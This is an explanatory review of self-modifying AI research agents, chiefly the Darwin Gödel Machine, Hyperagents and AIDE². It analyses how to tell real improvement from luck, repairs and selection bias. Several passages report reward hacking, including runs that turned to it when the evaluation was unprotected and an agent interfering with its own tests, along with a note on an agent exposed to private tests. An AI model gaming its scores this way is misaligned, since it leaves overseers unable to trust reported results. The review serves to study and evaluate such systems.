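# Evaluating whether self-modifying AI systems improve their research process, not only their code

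## Self-modifying research agents and the parts they can change

A self-modifying AI agent is a program that uses a language model to rewrite part of its own software, then tests the new version and keeps it if the results are good enough. The idea predates language models. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" that might follow once machines could design more capable machines, and by the 1980s researchers had built small programs that edited their own rules. Language models can now read and edit large codebases, so an agent can work on its own source code as it would on any other program.

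A few recent systems apply self-modification to research. Their agents train models, tune algorithms and run experiments, and the designers want them to get better at this work by rewriting themselves. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an economic motive in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Spending on research yields diminishing returns, which agents might offset by raising their own research efficiency. Rewritten agents often score higher than the originals. This may be because they do research better, because a rewrite removed a bug, or because the loop selected versions that happen to suit its own tests.

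### The parts of an agent

Every system discussed here starts from a base model, a trained language model such as Claude or Gemini that takes in text and returns text. A base model cannot open a file or run an experiment on its own, so the code around it does that. This code, called the harness, assembles each prompt, gives the model tools, stores what happened earlier, picks which attempt to continue from and checks the results. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) prefer the word "scaffold" in their survey of the field, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*.

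The survey sorts self-improving agents by which of the two parts changes. Updating the base model's parameters is slow, but it consolidates gains over many kinds of task. Changing the harness is usually faster and easier to undo. The three systems below all change the harness and leave the base model frozen, partly because training a model takes so much computation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, envision agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but leave this to future work for that reason.

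Two agents that call the same base model can do research very differently. One may refine its best attempt until its budget runs out, while another keeps several approaches going and drops the weak ones late. They may also differ in whether they reread their entire history before every step or only a short summary. An agent's research process is how it picks what to try, spends its budget, reads results, remembers, changes course and stops. Much of that process is editable code in the harness, so a code edit can change how the agent does research. Many edits to the same files, such as fixing a broken parser, leave the process unchanged.

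In a self-modifying system, the task agent works on the task itself, and the improver proposes changes to the system. Some papers call the improver the meta agent or the outer-loop agent. The designs differ most in whether one program fills both roles or each role has its own program.

### One cycle, and how tests replaced proofs

The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had an editing tool that could only overwrite whole files. A cycle that fixes this works as follows.

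1. Propose. The improver works from logs of failed attempts and writes a change to the harness, in this case a tool that replaces a single string of text.
2. Run. The loop sets the rewritten agent to work on a collection of tasks.
3. Score. A script marks the answers, and the average becomes the selection score, the number the loop uses to choose between versions.
4. Keep or discard. A fixed rule decides whether the new version stays available for later rounds.

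The next cycle then starts from one of the versions that survived.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, described in 2003, is the theoretical ancestor of these loops, but it sets a much stricter condition. It may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite raises its expected utility. A program built around a language model cannot produce such proofs. Zhang and colleagues note that even a tool for running tests, which seems sure to help a coding agent, may confuse the agent in a setup other than the one it was tuned for. They therefore replaced the proof with a benchmark trial.

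A trial gives only a noisy estimate for the tasks it includes, whereas a proof would hold for everything its axioms cover. Evaluation was also difficult for older systems. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, generated and tested its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that it depended on its user to interpret the output and prune unproductive rules. In modern loops an automatic score does that job, so which changes are kept depends heavily on what the score measures.

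### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen base model in a simple harness with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Its tasks come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, or from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Each new agent that still works goes into an archive, and any agent in the archive can become the parent of another.

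The loop draws parents at random, with weights. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, its weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

The left factor gives more weight to agents that score well, and the right factor gives more weight to agents the loop has not yet explored much. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the stronger agent has four working children, its weight falls to 0.1, about twice that of the weaker agent. The weaker agent therefore still has a real chance of being selected. Zhang and colleagues want this because a change that lowers the score today may lead to a better agent later.

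After the loop draws a parent, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, proposes what the parent should change. The paper's main text describes the parent as analysing its own logs, but the appendix shows that o1 does this, using a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand. The prompt includes the agent's code, the log of a failed attempt, the patch the agent submitted, the benchmark's private tests and the results of those tests. o1 is instructed to propose one improvement to general coding ability and phrase it as a GitHub issue, the usual format for a change request in software projects. The parent then makes the requested change to its own code, and the modified agent is its child. Showing o1 the private tests might lead to hard-coded answers, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and modifications by hand and saw no sign of any.

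The system tests each child agent in stages to save money. The first 10 tasks show whether the child can still edit code, and if it passes, it gets 50 more. On SWE-bench, agents that solve over 40 per cent of those 60 tasks and rank in the archive's top two go on to 200 tasks in total. A child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't outperform its parent. Its score matters later, when the loop draws new parents and when the researchers choose the best agent of the run. One SWE-bench run of 80 iterations took about two weeks and cost roughly 22,000 dollars.

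The agent can rewrite its tools, prompts and workflow, but not the prompt that steers o1, the parent-selection formula, the archive's rules or the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues base the recursive part of the design on the explicit assumption that modifying one's own code is a coding task, so an agent that scores higher on coding benchmarks should also be better at modifying itself. This is plausible for carrying out a change, but less obviously true of deciding which change is worth making, which is o1's role in this system.

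### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors, Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, with the earlier paper, starts from this weakness. The researchers argue that the assumption fails when the task is not coding, because an agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, does not necessarily get better at editing its own program. Adding another agent to improve the improver does not help, since that agent would also be fixed and would need an improver of its own, and so on without end.

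Their answer is to put the task agent and the improver into one Python program, the hyperagent, and let the improver edit all of it, including its own code. The researchers deliberately kept the first version simple. Its task agent makes a single call to the base model and returns the answer. Its improver receives a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase at a given location, along with the results of earlier evaluations and the number of iterations left. Unlike the older system, it has no hand-written diagnostic procedure, so a later improver can diagnose failures systematically only if an earlier one has written a procedure for doing so.

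The surrounding loop is close to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine. It samples parents with a similar formula, but sets the midpoint to the average score of the three best agents so far instead of fixing it at 50 per cent, so the midpoint rises as the best agents improve. A parent rewrites itself with access to the whole archive. The loop then scores the child and adds it to the archive if it compiles.

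Zhang and colleagues ran this design on four kinds of task: coding, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, writing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot, and grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In each domain they reserved some tasks for the final evaluation. This is a held-out test, meaning that its tasks played no part in choosing any change, checkpoint or setting. For paper review and mathematics grading they added a validation set, whose score guided parent selection, because agents that imitate human judgements overfit their training examples more easily.

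In the main experiments, the hyperagent could not change the parent-selection rule or the evaluation procedure. The researchers wrote both by hand and kept them fixed to isolate the effect of the hyperagent's changes to itself. In a preliminary experiment, they also let the system alter parent selection. They consider the fixed parts one of the design's limitations, but add that keeping them fixed makes experiments more stable and safer.

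### AIDE²

AIDE², from Weco AI, applies the idea to an agent that does a narrow but recognisable kind of research. AIDE² has two nested loops.

The inner loop is an ordinary research run. An agent receives a working codebase and a metric, edits the code, runs it, reads the score and tries again. The initial agent, AIDE₀, is a stripped-down version of the company's earlier machine-learning agent, AIDE. AIDE₀ builds a tree of attempts by drafting new approaches, debugging broken ones and improving promising ones, and it always continues from the attempt with the highest score. Each task has a fixed dollar budget that covers the model's tokens and the cost of running the code. When the budget runs out, the agent submits one solution it chooses.

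Two scores apply to that work. The public score is visible to the agent and guides its search. The private score comes from data the agent never sees, and it applies only to the solution handed in. Srikanth and colleagues define the grade of an agent *a* as the average private score over the *T* tasks:

$$g(a) = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_T}{T}$$

Here *s*₁ is the private score of the agent's submitted solution to the first task, *s*₂ the score on the second, and so on. In practice, every task runs several times and the scores are averaged. The tasks fall into three families: training machine-learning models, devising heuristics for combinatorial puzzles from programming contests, and engineering other agents' harnesses.

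The outer loop treats the inner agent as the code to optimise. An outer-loop agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the current best one, the incumbent. The new version runs on the whole set of tasks and replaces the incumbent only if its grade is higher. The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposals. A rewrite can change the inner agent's search policy, its memory and how it chooses what to submit, and the accepted rewrites changed both search and memory. The outer loop's selection rule stays fixed.

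The outer loop uses Claude Opus 4.7, and the inner loop uses Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model. Grading a candidate costs far more than proposing it, so the more expensive model runs in the outer loop, which makes fewer calls. Gemini 3 Flash also matched or slightly beat the more expensive models on the selection tasks at these budgets.

The fixed budget stops an agent from winning by spending more. In separate tests after the run, the caps were $5 per run on two of the benchmarks and $15 on a weather-forecasting task. The split between public and private scores keeps the inner agent from directly optimising the score used to select it. But the private score is not a held-out test of the run as a whole, because the outer loop used it to choose among up to a hundred agents. Srikanth and colleagues make the same distinction, using "first-order generalization" for solutions that hold up on a task's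 private data and "second-order generalization" for agents that hold up on benchmarks that never influenced selection.

Throughout the main run, the rewriting is done by an unchanging agent, AIDE_human, a production system that Weco's staff developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits, but the rewritten agent does not do the editing. They promoted one of the discovered agents to the outer loop only in a separate experiment.

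| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents (main experiments) | AIDE² (main run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses what to change | o1, with a hand-written prompt | the parent's own improver | AIDE_human |
| Writes the change | the parent agent | the parent's own improver | AIDE_human |
| A change can reach | the coding agent's tools, prompts and workflow | task agent and improver | the inner research agent |
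| A new version stays if | it compiles and can still edit code | it compiles | its grade beats the incumbent's |

### Product claims and process claims

A product claim is that the final system performs better than the initial one. A process claim is about how the system improves. It may be that gains accumulate from round to round, that they recur when someone runs the loop again from the start, or that they come from an improver that has become better at its job. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which examines the evidence for claims of recursive self-improvement, makes a similar distinction. It records whether a study claims accumulation, a better improvement process or acceleration, and separately considers whether test tasks were kept apart from selection tasks.

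In the main run of AIDE², the improver was AIDE_human throughout. If the final agent beat AIDE₀ on tasks that had no part in the selection, that would be good evidence for a product claim, but it could not show that the improver had got better. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent writes its own changes, so a better coder may well be a better improver, but a coding score supports this only if we assume that the two skills go together. Hyperagents can change their improver in any round, but the new improver may be no better than the old one, and we can't tell from the final score alone because the task agent has been changing too. The relevant measure is the improver gain, which is the extra improvement that a later improver produces over an earlier one from the same start and with the same budget. A swap test measures it by giving both improvers identical starting systems and comparing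 what they build.

The word "process" can mislead here, because an agent's research process is how it does research, while a process claim is about how the agent came to improve. AIDE² produces an agent that itself does research, and Srikanth and colleagues interpret a higher grade at fixed cost as greater research efficiency. But the higher grade might equally come from a repair that didn't change how the agent works. When any self-modifying research agent beats its predecessor, evaluators still need to find out whether the rewrites changed how it does research and whether the system has become better at producing such rewrites.

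## Telling a change of research method from a repair to the code

An agent's research method is part of its harness, so reading an edit is not enough to tell whether the method has changed. In *Hyperagents*, for example, the initial paper-review agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an interface failure rather than a lack of reviewing ability. Part of the early gain came from learning the format. Later versions replaced a prompt that told the model to be rigorous with a multi-stage review that used checklists and decision rules. Both changes were edits to the task agent's code, and the score would rise after either, but only the later one changed how the agent reviews papers.

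### A definition based on behaviour

A change to an agent is a change of method if, across many tasks, it alters what the agent tries, how the agent uses its budget, what it concludes from its results or when it stops. A repair to the code lets the agent carry out decisions it was already making.

The condition about many tasks excludes tricks that work on only one. For example, a hint about one contest problem, hard-coded into a prompt, changes only what the agent tries on that problem. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its six-level scale for self-improving robots, which ranks gains across several tasks above gains on a single task because the latter may be specific to that task.

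The definition is harder to apply than it looks, because faults in the code also affect behaviour. AIDE₀ pastes the code and output of every earlier attempt into its prompts, and a run ends early if the prompt outgrows the base model's context window, the most text the model can take in. This cut short five of its runs on FML-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems. Preventing the crash would change when the agent stops without improving its judgement about when to stop. Evaluators therefore need to compare the old and new versions of the agent at points where the old code was working. If both have the same information and neither hits the fault, a difference in what they do next is a difference in method.

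Sorting edits by the part of the system they alter does not separate changes of research method from code repairs. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* distinguishes changes to the current task's answer, the state an agent keeps for later tasks, the improver, and the evaluator. A parser fix is a code repair and a new search policy is a change of method, but both change the state kept for later tasks, because both stay in the harness and affect those tasks.

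A change of method can also make an agent worse. During the AIDE² runs, the outer loop proposed two changes to how an agent searches. One split the agent's attempts into separate populations that occasionally exchange members, and it scored 0.021 below the incumbent. The other let a language model choose between attempts in pairwise tournaments, and it scored 0.090 below, so the loop rejected both.

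### The search policy of AIDE₈₅

In the main run of AIDE², the outer loop accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues describe the final agent, AIDE₈₅, in detail.

AIDE₀ always extends the highest-scoring attempt. AIDE₈₅ first chooses one of five drafting strategies, labelled conservative, aggressive rewrite, ensemble, tuned specialist and robust simple, and then extends the best attempt with that label. Each new attempt inherits its label from the attempt it extends.

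The choice of strategy is a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to divide coins among slot machines with unknown payouts. AIDE₈₅ makes 70 per cent of these choices with a standard rule called UCB1. In its textbook form, UCB1 picks the strategy *j* with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_j}}$$

Here x̄ⱼ is the strategy's average result so far, nⱼ is how often the agent has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries. Suppose that after 20 tries, the agent has tried one strategy ten times, with an average result of 0.8, and another twice, with an average of 0.6. Their values are about 1.57 and 2.33, so the agent tries the second one next. In the remaining 30 per cent of steps, AIDE₈₅ picks a strategy at random, with a higher probability for those that have produced higher best scores.

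Every five steps, AIDE₈₅ also takes the best attempt of the whole run and improves it under a different strategy, a move called forking. Forking keeps a strong solution that a fresh draft would discard, and it changes the strategy because refining under the same one yields smaller and smaller gains once progress stalls. The dollar budget, rather than either agent, determines when a run ends, but forking affects how long AIDE₈₅ stays with one line of work.

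One way to check whether such rules change behaviour is to compare traces, the records of what each agent tried and in what order. Srikanth and colleagues plotted each agent's first 60 attempts on a task from ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems from programming contests that was not used in selection. Nearly all of AIDE₀'s attempts descended from one draft, whereas AIDE₈₅ kept developing several strategies.

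The difference probably holds across many tasks, because nothing in the new rules is specific to contest problems, but a single task is not enough to show this. For better evidence, evaluators could measure the share of attempts that descend from the most productive draft in every run of both agents. They would also need to compare repeated runs of the same agent, because traces vary by chance even when the code is identical.

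### Shorter prompts: a better method or cheaper steps?

AIDE₈₅ replaces the full history in its drafting and improvement prompts with a short summary of the starting code and recent attempts. Its prompts stay roughly the same length throughout a run, while AIDE₀'s keep growing. By the end of a run, the median reduction in prompt length is about 7-fold on the machine-learning competitions of MLE-Bench, over 40-fold on the weather-forecasting task, and about 50-fold on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench.

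When at least 15 per cent of a run's attempts have bugs, AIDE₈₅ also restores part of the history by adding up to three recurring error messages to its prompts. This failure memory is a change of method in runs where it switches on, because it lets past failures influence what the agent tries next. It does nothing on tasks where bugs are rare, so a record of how often it switched on in each benchmark would show how much of AIDE₈₅'s behaviour it could explain.

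The summaries are harder to classify. When a run has a fixed dollar budget, saving tokens on prompts leaves more money for further attempts. If the agent chooses those attempts by the same rules as before, its method has not changed. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) reports a plainer saving of this kind. Its agent, like the first one in the Darwin Gödel Machine, could only overwrite whole files, which used many tokens. It soon wrote tools that edit a range of lines or apply a list of differences.

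Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, distinguish extra search within a fixed setup from rewriting the harness so that the agent can find edits it couldn't find before. In their example, an agent writes a script that isolates tests and reuses it in later rounds, which lets it find patches it previously couldn't check. By this standard, a shorter prompt that only allows more attempts is extra search. The definition of a method change used here is broader because it also includes better choices among edits the agent could already make. AIDE₈₅'s bandit rule, for example, changes which solutions the agent looks for, though it may not make any new ones possible to find.

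The summaries also change what the model sees. When an old attempt drops out of the summary, it can no longer distract the model, but the model also can't use it to avoid repeating a mistake. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, found a case where more context helped. They ran a loop that rewrites its own harness on web-navigation tasks, and the score on the development tasks rose from 0.234 to 0.375. A single edit, which kept the two most recent web pages in the prompt instead of one, accounted for 0.12 of that rise. Prompt length alone is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent is working better.

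Srikanth and colleagues claim that AIDE₈₅'s shorter prompts make each step more effective and also let it take more steps for the same money. Capping steps instead of dollars helps to separate the two benefits, because a cheaper step then doesn't allow extra steps. FML-Bench caps runs at 100 steps, and AIDE₈₅ still achieved an average improvement of 19.9 per cent there, against 15.0 for AIDE₀. The five crashed runs, out of 54, cannot explain much of this gap, because each would have had to score about 53 percentage points higher to close it.

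Cheaper steps therefore do not fully explain AIDE₈₅'s gains. But the FML-Bench result reflects the new search policy and the summaries together, so it does not show that the summaries improve each step. A cleaner test would add only the summaries to AIDE₀, then run it once under a dollar cap and once under a step cap. If it beat the original AIDE₀ only under the dollar cap, the summaries would be helping mainly by making steps cheaper.

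### A penalty with no effect and a repaired scoring script

AIDE₈₅ also has a new rule for choosing what to submit. It penalises each candidate by its distance from the median of the top candidates, to avoid picking a solution that scored well by luck. As described, this changes what the agent concludes from its evidence.

Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the recorded candidates from the held-out runs to check whether the penalty would have changed the choice. The choice never changed, because the penalty preserves the order of the candidates. For example, if three candidates score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and the penalty subtracts half of each score's distance from the median, the adjusted scores are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.65, and the first candidate still wins. The penalty is new code that looks like scientific caution, but it changed no decision, so by the definition above it is not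 a change of method.

Replay takes little compute because it needs no new runs, and it works well for a final choice, when all the evidence is already in the record. It is less informative about decisions made earlier in a run. Evaluators can replay the choice of which attempt to extend, but once the old and new rules disagree, the record lacks the results the new agent would have produced.

Two other additions are small. A guard prompts the model again when it returns fewer than 40 characters of code, which is a repair. A standing instruction states that hidden data will determine the model's score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. This instruction might change what the model tries, but testing that would require comparing runs with and without it. The discovered agents also reward-hacked less often on a separate set of tasks. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that these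 additions may be the reason, though they could not identify which rewrites were responsible.

The remaining change concerns the evaluation. On one task, the held-out scoring script crashed on every test case whenever one failed. AIDE₈₅ includes a patch that stops one failure from affecting the other cases. The agent described the patch as "a narrow, low-risk intervention" that would leave the search unchanged. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation when it could have exploited it.

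The patch could still have raised the grade by itself. This is an inference from how the grade works, since no reported experiment measures the patch's effect. Before the patch, a solution that failed one test case lost credit for all of them, and afterwards it would lose credit only for that one. The grade is an average over *T* tasks, so if the patch raised the task's score by *d*, the grade would rise by *d*/*T* without any improvement in the agent's research. As an invented example, with 20 tasks and a rise of 0.5 on one of them, the grade would rise by 0.025, a third of the total gain in the main run.

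The real effect depends on how often solutions failed some test cases but not others. Evaluators could measure it by rescoring the earlier agents' saved solutions with the repaired script. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* would call this a change to the evaluator, and scores from before and after such a change are not on the same scale. The patch cannot explain AIDE₈₅'s gains on the outside benchmarks, because those benchmarks share no tasks with the selection set.

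### Removing one component at a time

Traces and replays show whether behaviour changed. To find out whether a change helped, researchers use an ablation, in which they remove one component from the finished agent, run it again and measure how much the score falls. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which components drive AIDE₈₅'s performance and which, if any, are unused leftovers from earlier steps. Its higher scores are therefore evidence that the rewrites helped as a whole, but don't show whether the bandit rule or the summaries contributed.

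Tian and colleagues went further with a different kind of agent. They evolved harnesses for two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, on a travel-planning benchmark with 48 development tasks and 72 held-out tasks. A plan the agent fails to deliver scores zero, so the overall score *S* is the share of tasks with a delivered plan, *r*, times the average quality of those plans, *q*. If *r* rises to *r′*, the change in score splits exactly into two parts:

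$$\Delta S = q\,\Delta r + r'\,\Delta q$$

For the 4B model, the development score rose from 0.156 to 0.292. Delivery went up from 59 to 88 per cent, which accounts for 0.077 of the gain, and higher average quality accounts for 0.058. There is little sign that the agent plans better, though. On tasks where both the bare model and the full evolved harness delivered a plan, Tian and colleagues found that the scores differed by just 0.011 in development and 0.022 on held-out tasks, and they treat anything below 0.035 as noise. The evolved harness mostly helped the agent finish plans it would otherwise have lost to loops or an exhausted step limit. This is more than a code fix by the definition above, because an agent that stops repeating a failed call spends its budget differently. The 9B model already delivered 97 per cent of its plans, and its gain came from higher quality, which rose from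 0.309 to 0.392.

In ablations of the 9B model's harness, several parts made no measurable difference. Removing the mid-run checkpoint, the gate that checks a plan before submission, or the rules that block certain calls changed the development score by less than 0.02. Removing a file of lessons that the loop had written lowered the score by 0.049, and removing the ledger that tracks the plan's state, along with the controls that depend on it, lowered it by 0.088.

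These two losses cannot be added, because they sum to 0.137, nearly twice the 0.076 by which the ledger and lessons together beat the bare model. The ledger alone was no better than the bare model within noise, so the two parts work only in combination, and removing either one removes their joint benefit. The size of a loss also depends on the test tasks. On the 4B model, removing the submission gate caused no loss on the development tasks but a loss of 0.077 on the held-out ones, where delivery fell from 88 to 73 per cent.

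Testing components separately has the same problem when researchers assemble a harness from parts. *Learning from Research* (2026) combined separately evolved modules on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. One skills module scored 75.4 per cent by itself and another scored 73.7, yet replacing the stronger module with the weaker one raised the combined harness's score from 80.7 to 84.8 per cent. AIDE₈₅'s components probably interact too, because forking switches the best attempt to a different strategy and has no purpose if an ablation removes the strategies.

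An ablation is more informative when it records behaviour as well as the score. An experiment in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) used an agent that speeds up low-level code by reducing the number of processor cycles it takes. The full system reached 1,138 cycles and completed its 100 rounds without reward hacking. Without the written skills that guide the improver, the best run reached only 1,407 cycles, and runs did not consistently last the full 100 rounds. Without the harness that protects the evaluation, two of the three runs turned to reward hacking and produced no valid result. The best score alone would have made the harness seem almost unnecessary, because the remaining run reached 1,167 cycles, close to the full system's result.

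Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed, but did not run, an experiment that holds the base model fixed and adds capabilities to the harness one at a time. They would measure the gain from each round of revision and how many tasks the agent can solve when it gets many tries. If a new component raises the success rate on the first try but not the number of tasks ever solved, it has made the search more efficient without expanding what the agent can solve.

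### Does better coding mean better self-improvement?

These checks concern the agent that does the research. The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems are based on a separate argument, which links that agent's skill to the improver's.

1. The agent improves itself by editing its own code.
2. Editing its own code is a coding task and needs the skills that coding benchmarks measure.
3. The loop favours agents that score higher on those benchmarks, so coding skill rises over the run.
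4. Later agents are therefore better at improving themselves.

The first premise is true by design, and there is good evidence for the third within coding. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports a rise from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the loop had not used for selection.

The second premise is the weak one. Improving an agent involves finding out why it fails, choosing a change that would help on future tasks, and writing that change. A coding benchmark mostly tests the writing, because each task comes with a description of what is wrong or what to build. Robeyns and colleagues note that small, inexpensive models can solve many of their benchmark tasks, while improving the agent is a long and complicated task that needs a powerful model. An agent could therefore get better at the benchmark without getting better at improving agents.

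An experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine supports the argument within coding. With a fixed modifying agent, the loop still found improvements in early iterations, but the gains soon tapered off. The full system, in which improved coders make the later modifications, kept progressing. However, the two runs also went on to modify different agents, so the comparison does not isolate the modifier's skill.

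Results from another system suggest that coding skill may matter less than the argument assumes. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) kept the task agent's base model fixed on Go programming tasks and tried three models as the improver: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the much weaker GPT-OSS-20B. The weakest matched the gains of the strongest. The paper attributes this to the way its loop organises diagnostic information, but adds that an improver must still be able to follow instructions and write valid edits. All three improvers fixed the same prominent fault, in which the agent interfered with its own tests. Fixing such an obvious fault may not take a skilled improver, and the result comes from one language and one task model, so it does not contradict the experience of Robeyns and colleagues with harder changes.

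Some designers no longer rely on an agent's own score alone to decide which agents to build on. Srikanth and colleagues note that the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, chooses agents by the success of their descendants. This would add little if the agents that code best also reliably produced the best descendants.

Outside coding, the main reason to accept the second premise no longer applies, because the benchmark doesn't measure coding. Zhang and colleagues make this objection with the example of an agent that learns to write better poetry. They also ran the original Darwin Gödel Machine five times on each of two other kinds of task, predicting paper acceptances and designing robot rewards. Its median test score was 0.0 on both. After they rewrote its fixed instruction step by hand for each domain, the median rose to 0.590 for paper acceptances and 0.348 for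 robot rewards.

Zhang and colleagues expected the original version to fail because its instruction step was built for coding agents. The failure therefore doesn't establish whether the agents were poor at modifying themselves or competently carried out unsuitable instructions. The recovery after the hand-written changes suggests that deciding what to change was a large part of the problem.

Research agents lie somewhere between these cases. All the tasks in AIDE² involve improving code against a metric, and some of that code is other agents' harnesses, which are similar to what AIDE²'s own outer loop works on. The second premise is therefore more plausible for AIDE² than for an agent trained on bug reports. The outer loop still has to determine from noisy grades whether a whole research agent has improved.

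## Why accepted changes and rising scores can mislead

If a loop replaces its current agent only when a rewrite scores higher, its best score can never fall. In the main run of AIDE², the best score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Some rise would have appeared even if no rewrite had produced a better agent, because every score includes some luck and the loop keeps the highest.

Scores in AIDE² vary by chance because the agent's search takes a different path each time it attempts a task, and the score of any one solution can also vary. Srikanth and colleagues average several runs per task, which reduces this noise but does not remove it. Picking the highest of many noisy scores therefore favours lucky candidates, an effect known as the winner's curse. If ten agents all have a true grade of 0.70, and their measured grades scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest measured grade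 will be about 0.73 on average.

### A loop in which nothing improves

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calculates how much apparent progress luck alone can produce. It treats the selection score *r* of a candidate *c* as the candidate's true performance *u* plus an error *e*:

$$r(c) = u(c) + e(c)$$

The loop scores the initial system and then *N* proposals, and accepts each proposal that scores higher than the incumbent. Every proposal has the same true performance as the initial system. The scoring errors are independent and come from one continuous distribution with standard deviation σ.

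Such a loop accepts a proposal exactly when its score is the highest so far. The first proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the initial system, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of being the highest of three, and so on. The expected number of accepted proposals is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{N+1}$$

The expected number of accepted changes is 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected gain in score is σ times the expected maximum of *N* + 1 standard normal draws, which is 2.51 for 99 proposals. With 99 proposals, a loop that makes no progress would therefore accept about four changes and report a gain of about 2.5σ on average, while an unbiased test outside the loop would show an average gain of zero.

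### The acceptance record of AIDE²

The main run of AIDE² made 99 proposals and accepted seven. Two more complete runs under the same protocol accepted two and four. The three runs averaged 4.3 acceptances, almost exactly what the calculation gives for a loop without progress. Seven is higher, but under the same assumptions about 11 per cent of loops without progress would accept at least that many. The number of accepted proposals therefore does not show that any of them helped.

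The size of the rise is more informative, but only if we know how much repeated grades of the same agent vary. The grade rose by 0.075, and 0.075 divided by 2.51 is about 0.03. If repeated grades had a standard deviation of 0.03, luck would produce the whole rise on average. If the standard deviation were 0.01, luck would produce a third of it.

Srikanth and colleagues do not report this standard deviation. They describe rejected proposals that scored 0.004 to 0.007 below the incumbent as within noise, which suggests a minimum for the noise but no maximum. MLE-Bench scores also run from 0 to 1, so they allow a rough comparison. The standard errors of the agents' averages on MLE-Bench were between 0.005 and 0.011, and similar noise in the selection grade would give a spurious gain of 0.013 to 0.028, well short of 0.075. But the MLE-Bench averages cover 22 competitions with three runs each,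 and the selection tasks may be noisier. One selection task had the faulty scoring script that AIDE₈₅ repaired, which would make its score unusually erratic.

The timing of the acceptances is some evidence against pure luck. In a loop that makes no progress, new highs become rarer as the run continues, so most acceptances come early. Such a loop would accept about 1.3 proposals on average from step 28 onwards, whereas AIDE² accepted five. Starting the count at step 28 exaggerates the difference, because AIDE² accepted a proposal at that step. In the second half of the run, AIDE² accepted two rewrites, compared with an average of 0.7 for a loop without progress, and about 15 per cent of such loops would accept at least two.

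The calculation is a reference point for AIDE² and not a model of it, for several reasons:

- It assumes that every proposal receives a score, whereas proposals with bugs got no grade in AIDE². If only 49 of the 99 had received one, to take an invented figure, the expected number of acceptances would fall to 3.5 and the expected gain to 2.25 standard deviations.
- It assumes independent errors, but all the agents face the same tasks. Luck that two agents share cancels when the loop compares them, and with perfectly correlated errors the loop would accept nothing.
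- It assumes that no proposal is worse than the initial system. One early AIDE² candidate scored only 0.565, and a proposal that bad has little chance of a lucky win.

Only benchmarks that had no part in selection can show whether the final agent is better. AIDE₈₅ outscored AIDE₀ on four such benchmarks, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. But Srikanth and colleagues ran only two of the seven accepted agents on those benchmarks, so the results don't show which rewrites helped.

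A false acceptance also affects later rounds. The loop next edits the agent that scored well by luck, and every later proposal must beat that agent's inflated grade, so the loop rejects a rewrite whose gain is real but smaller. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a single noisy comparison can derail the search. Grading each newly accepted agent again, and using only the second grade as the one to beat, would remove this inflation.

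### When a private score stops being held out

AIDE² hides its private score from the agents it grades. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score but lost to it on the private one. Without the private score, the loop might have kept them.

The outer loop, however, uses the private grade both to choose the incumbent and to write the next proposal. After 99 rounds, the surviving agent may be partly fitted to this set of private data. The grade can therefore be a biased test of the agent, because the loop selected the agent using that grade, even when it is a fair test of a single solution that the agent wrote without seeing the grade.

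A test stops being held out in the same way if researchers use it to pick the best checkpoint at the end of a run. Each evaluation on the test is another draw, and they keep the highest score. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* gives an example from a system called Athanor. Its researchers evaluated 23 of their best candidates again with new random seeds, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. If the first scores had been typical, a split that uneven would be very unlikely (p = 0.003). Another system, A-Evolve-Training, took feedback from a public leaderboard. The scores that guided its development reached new highs, but its results on the external target did not improve.

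### Judges that share the same errors

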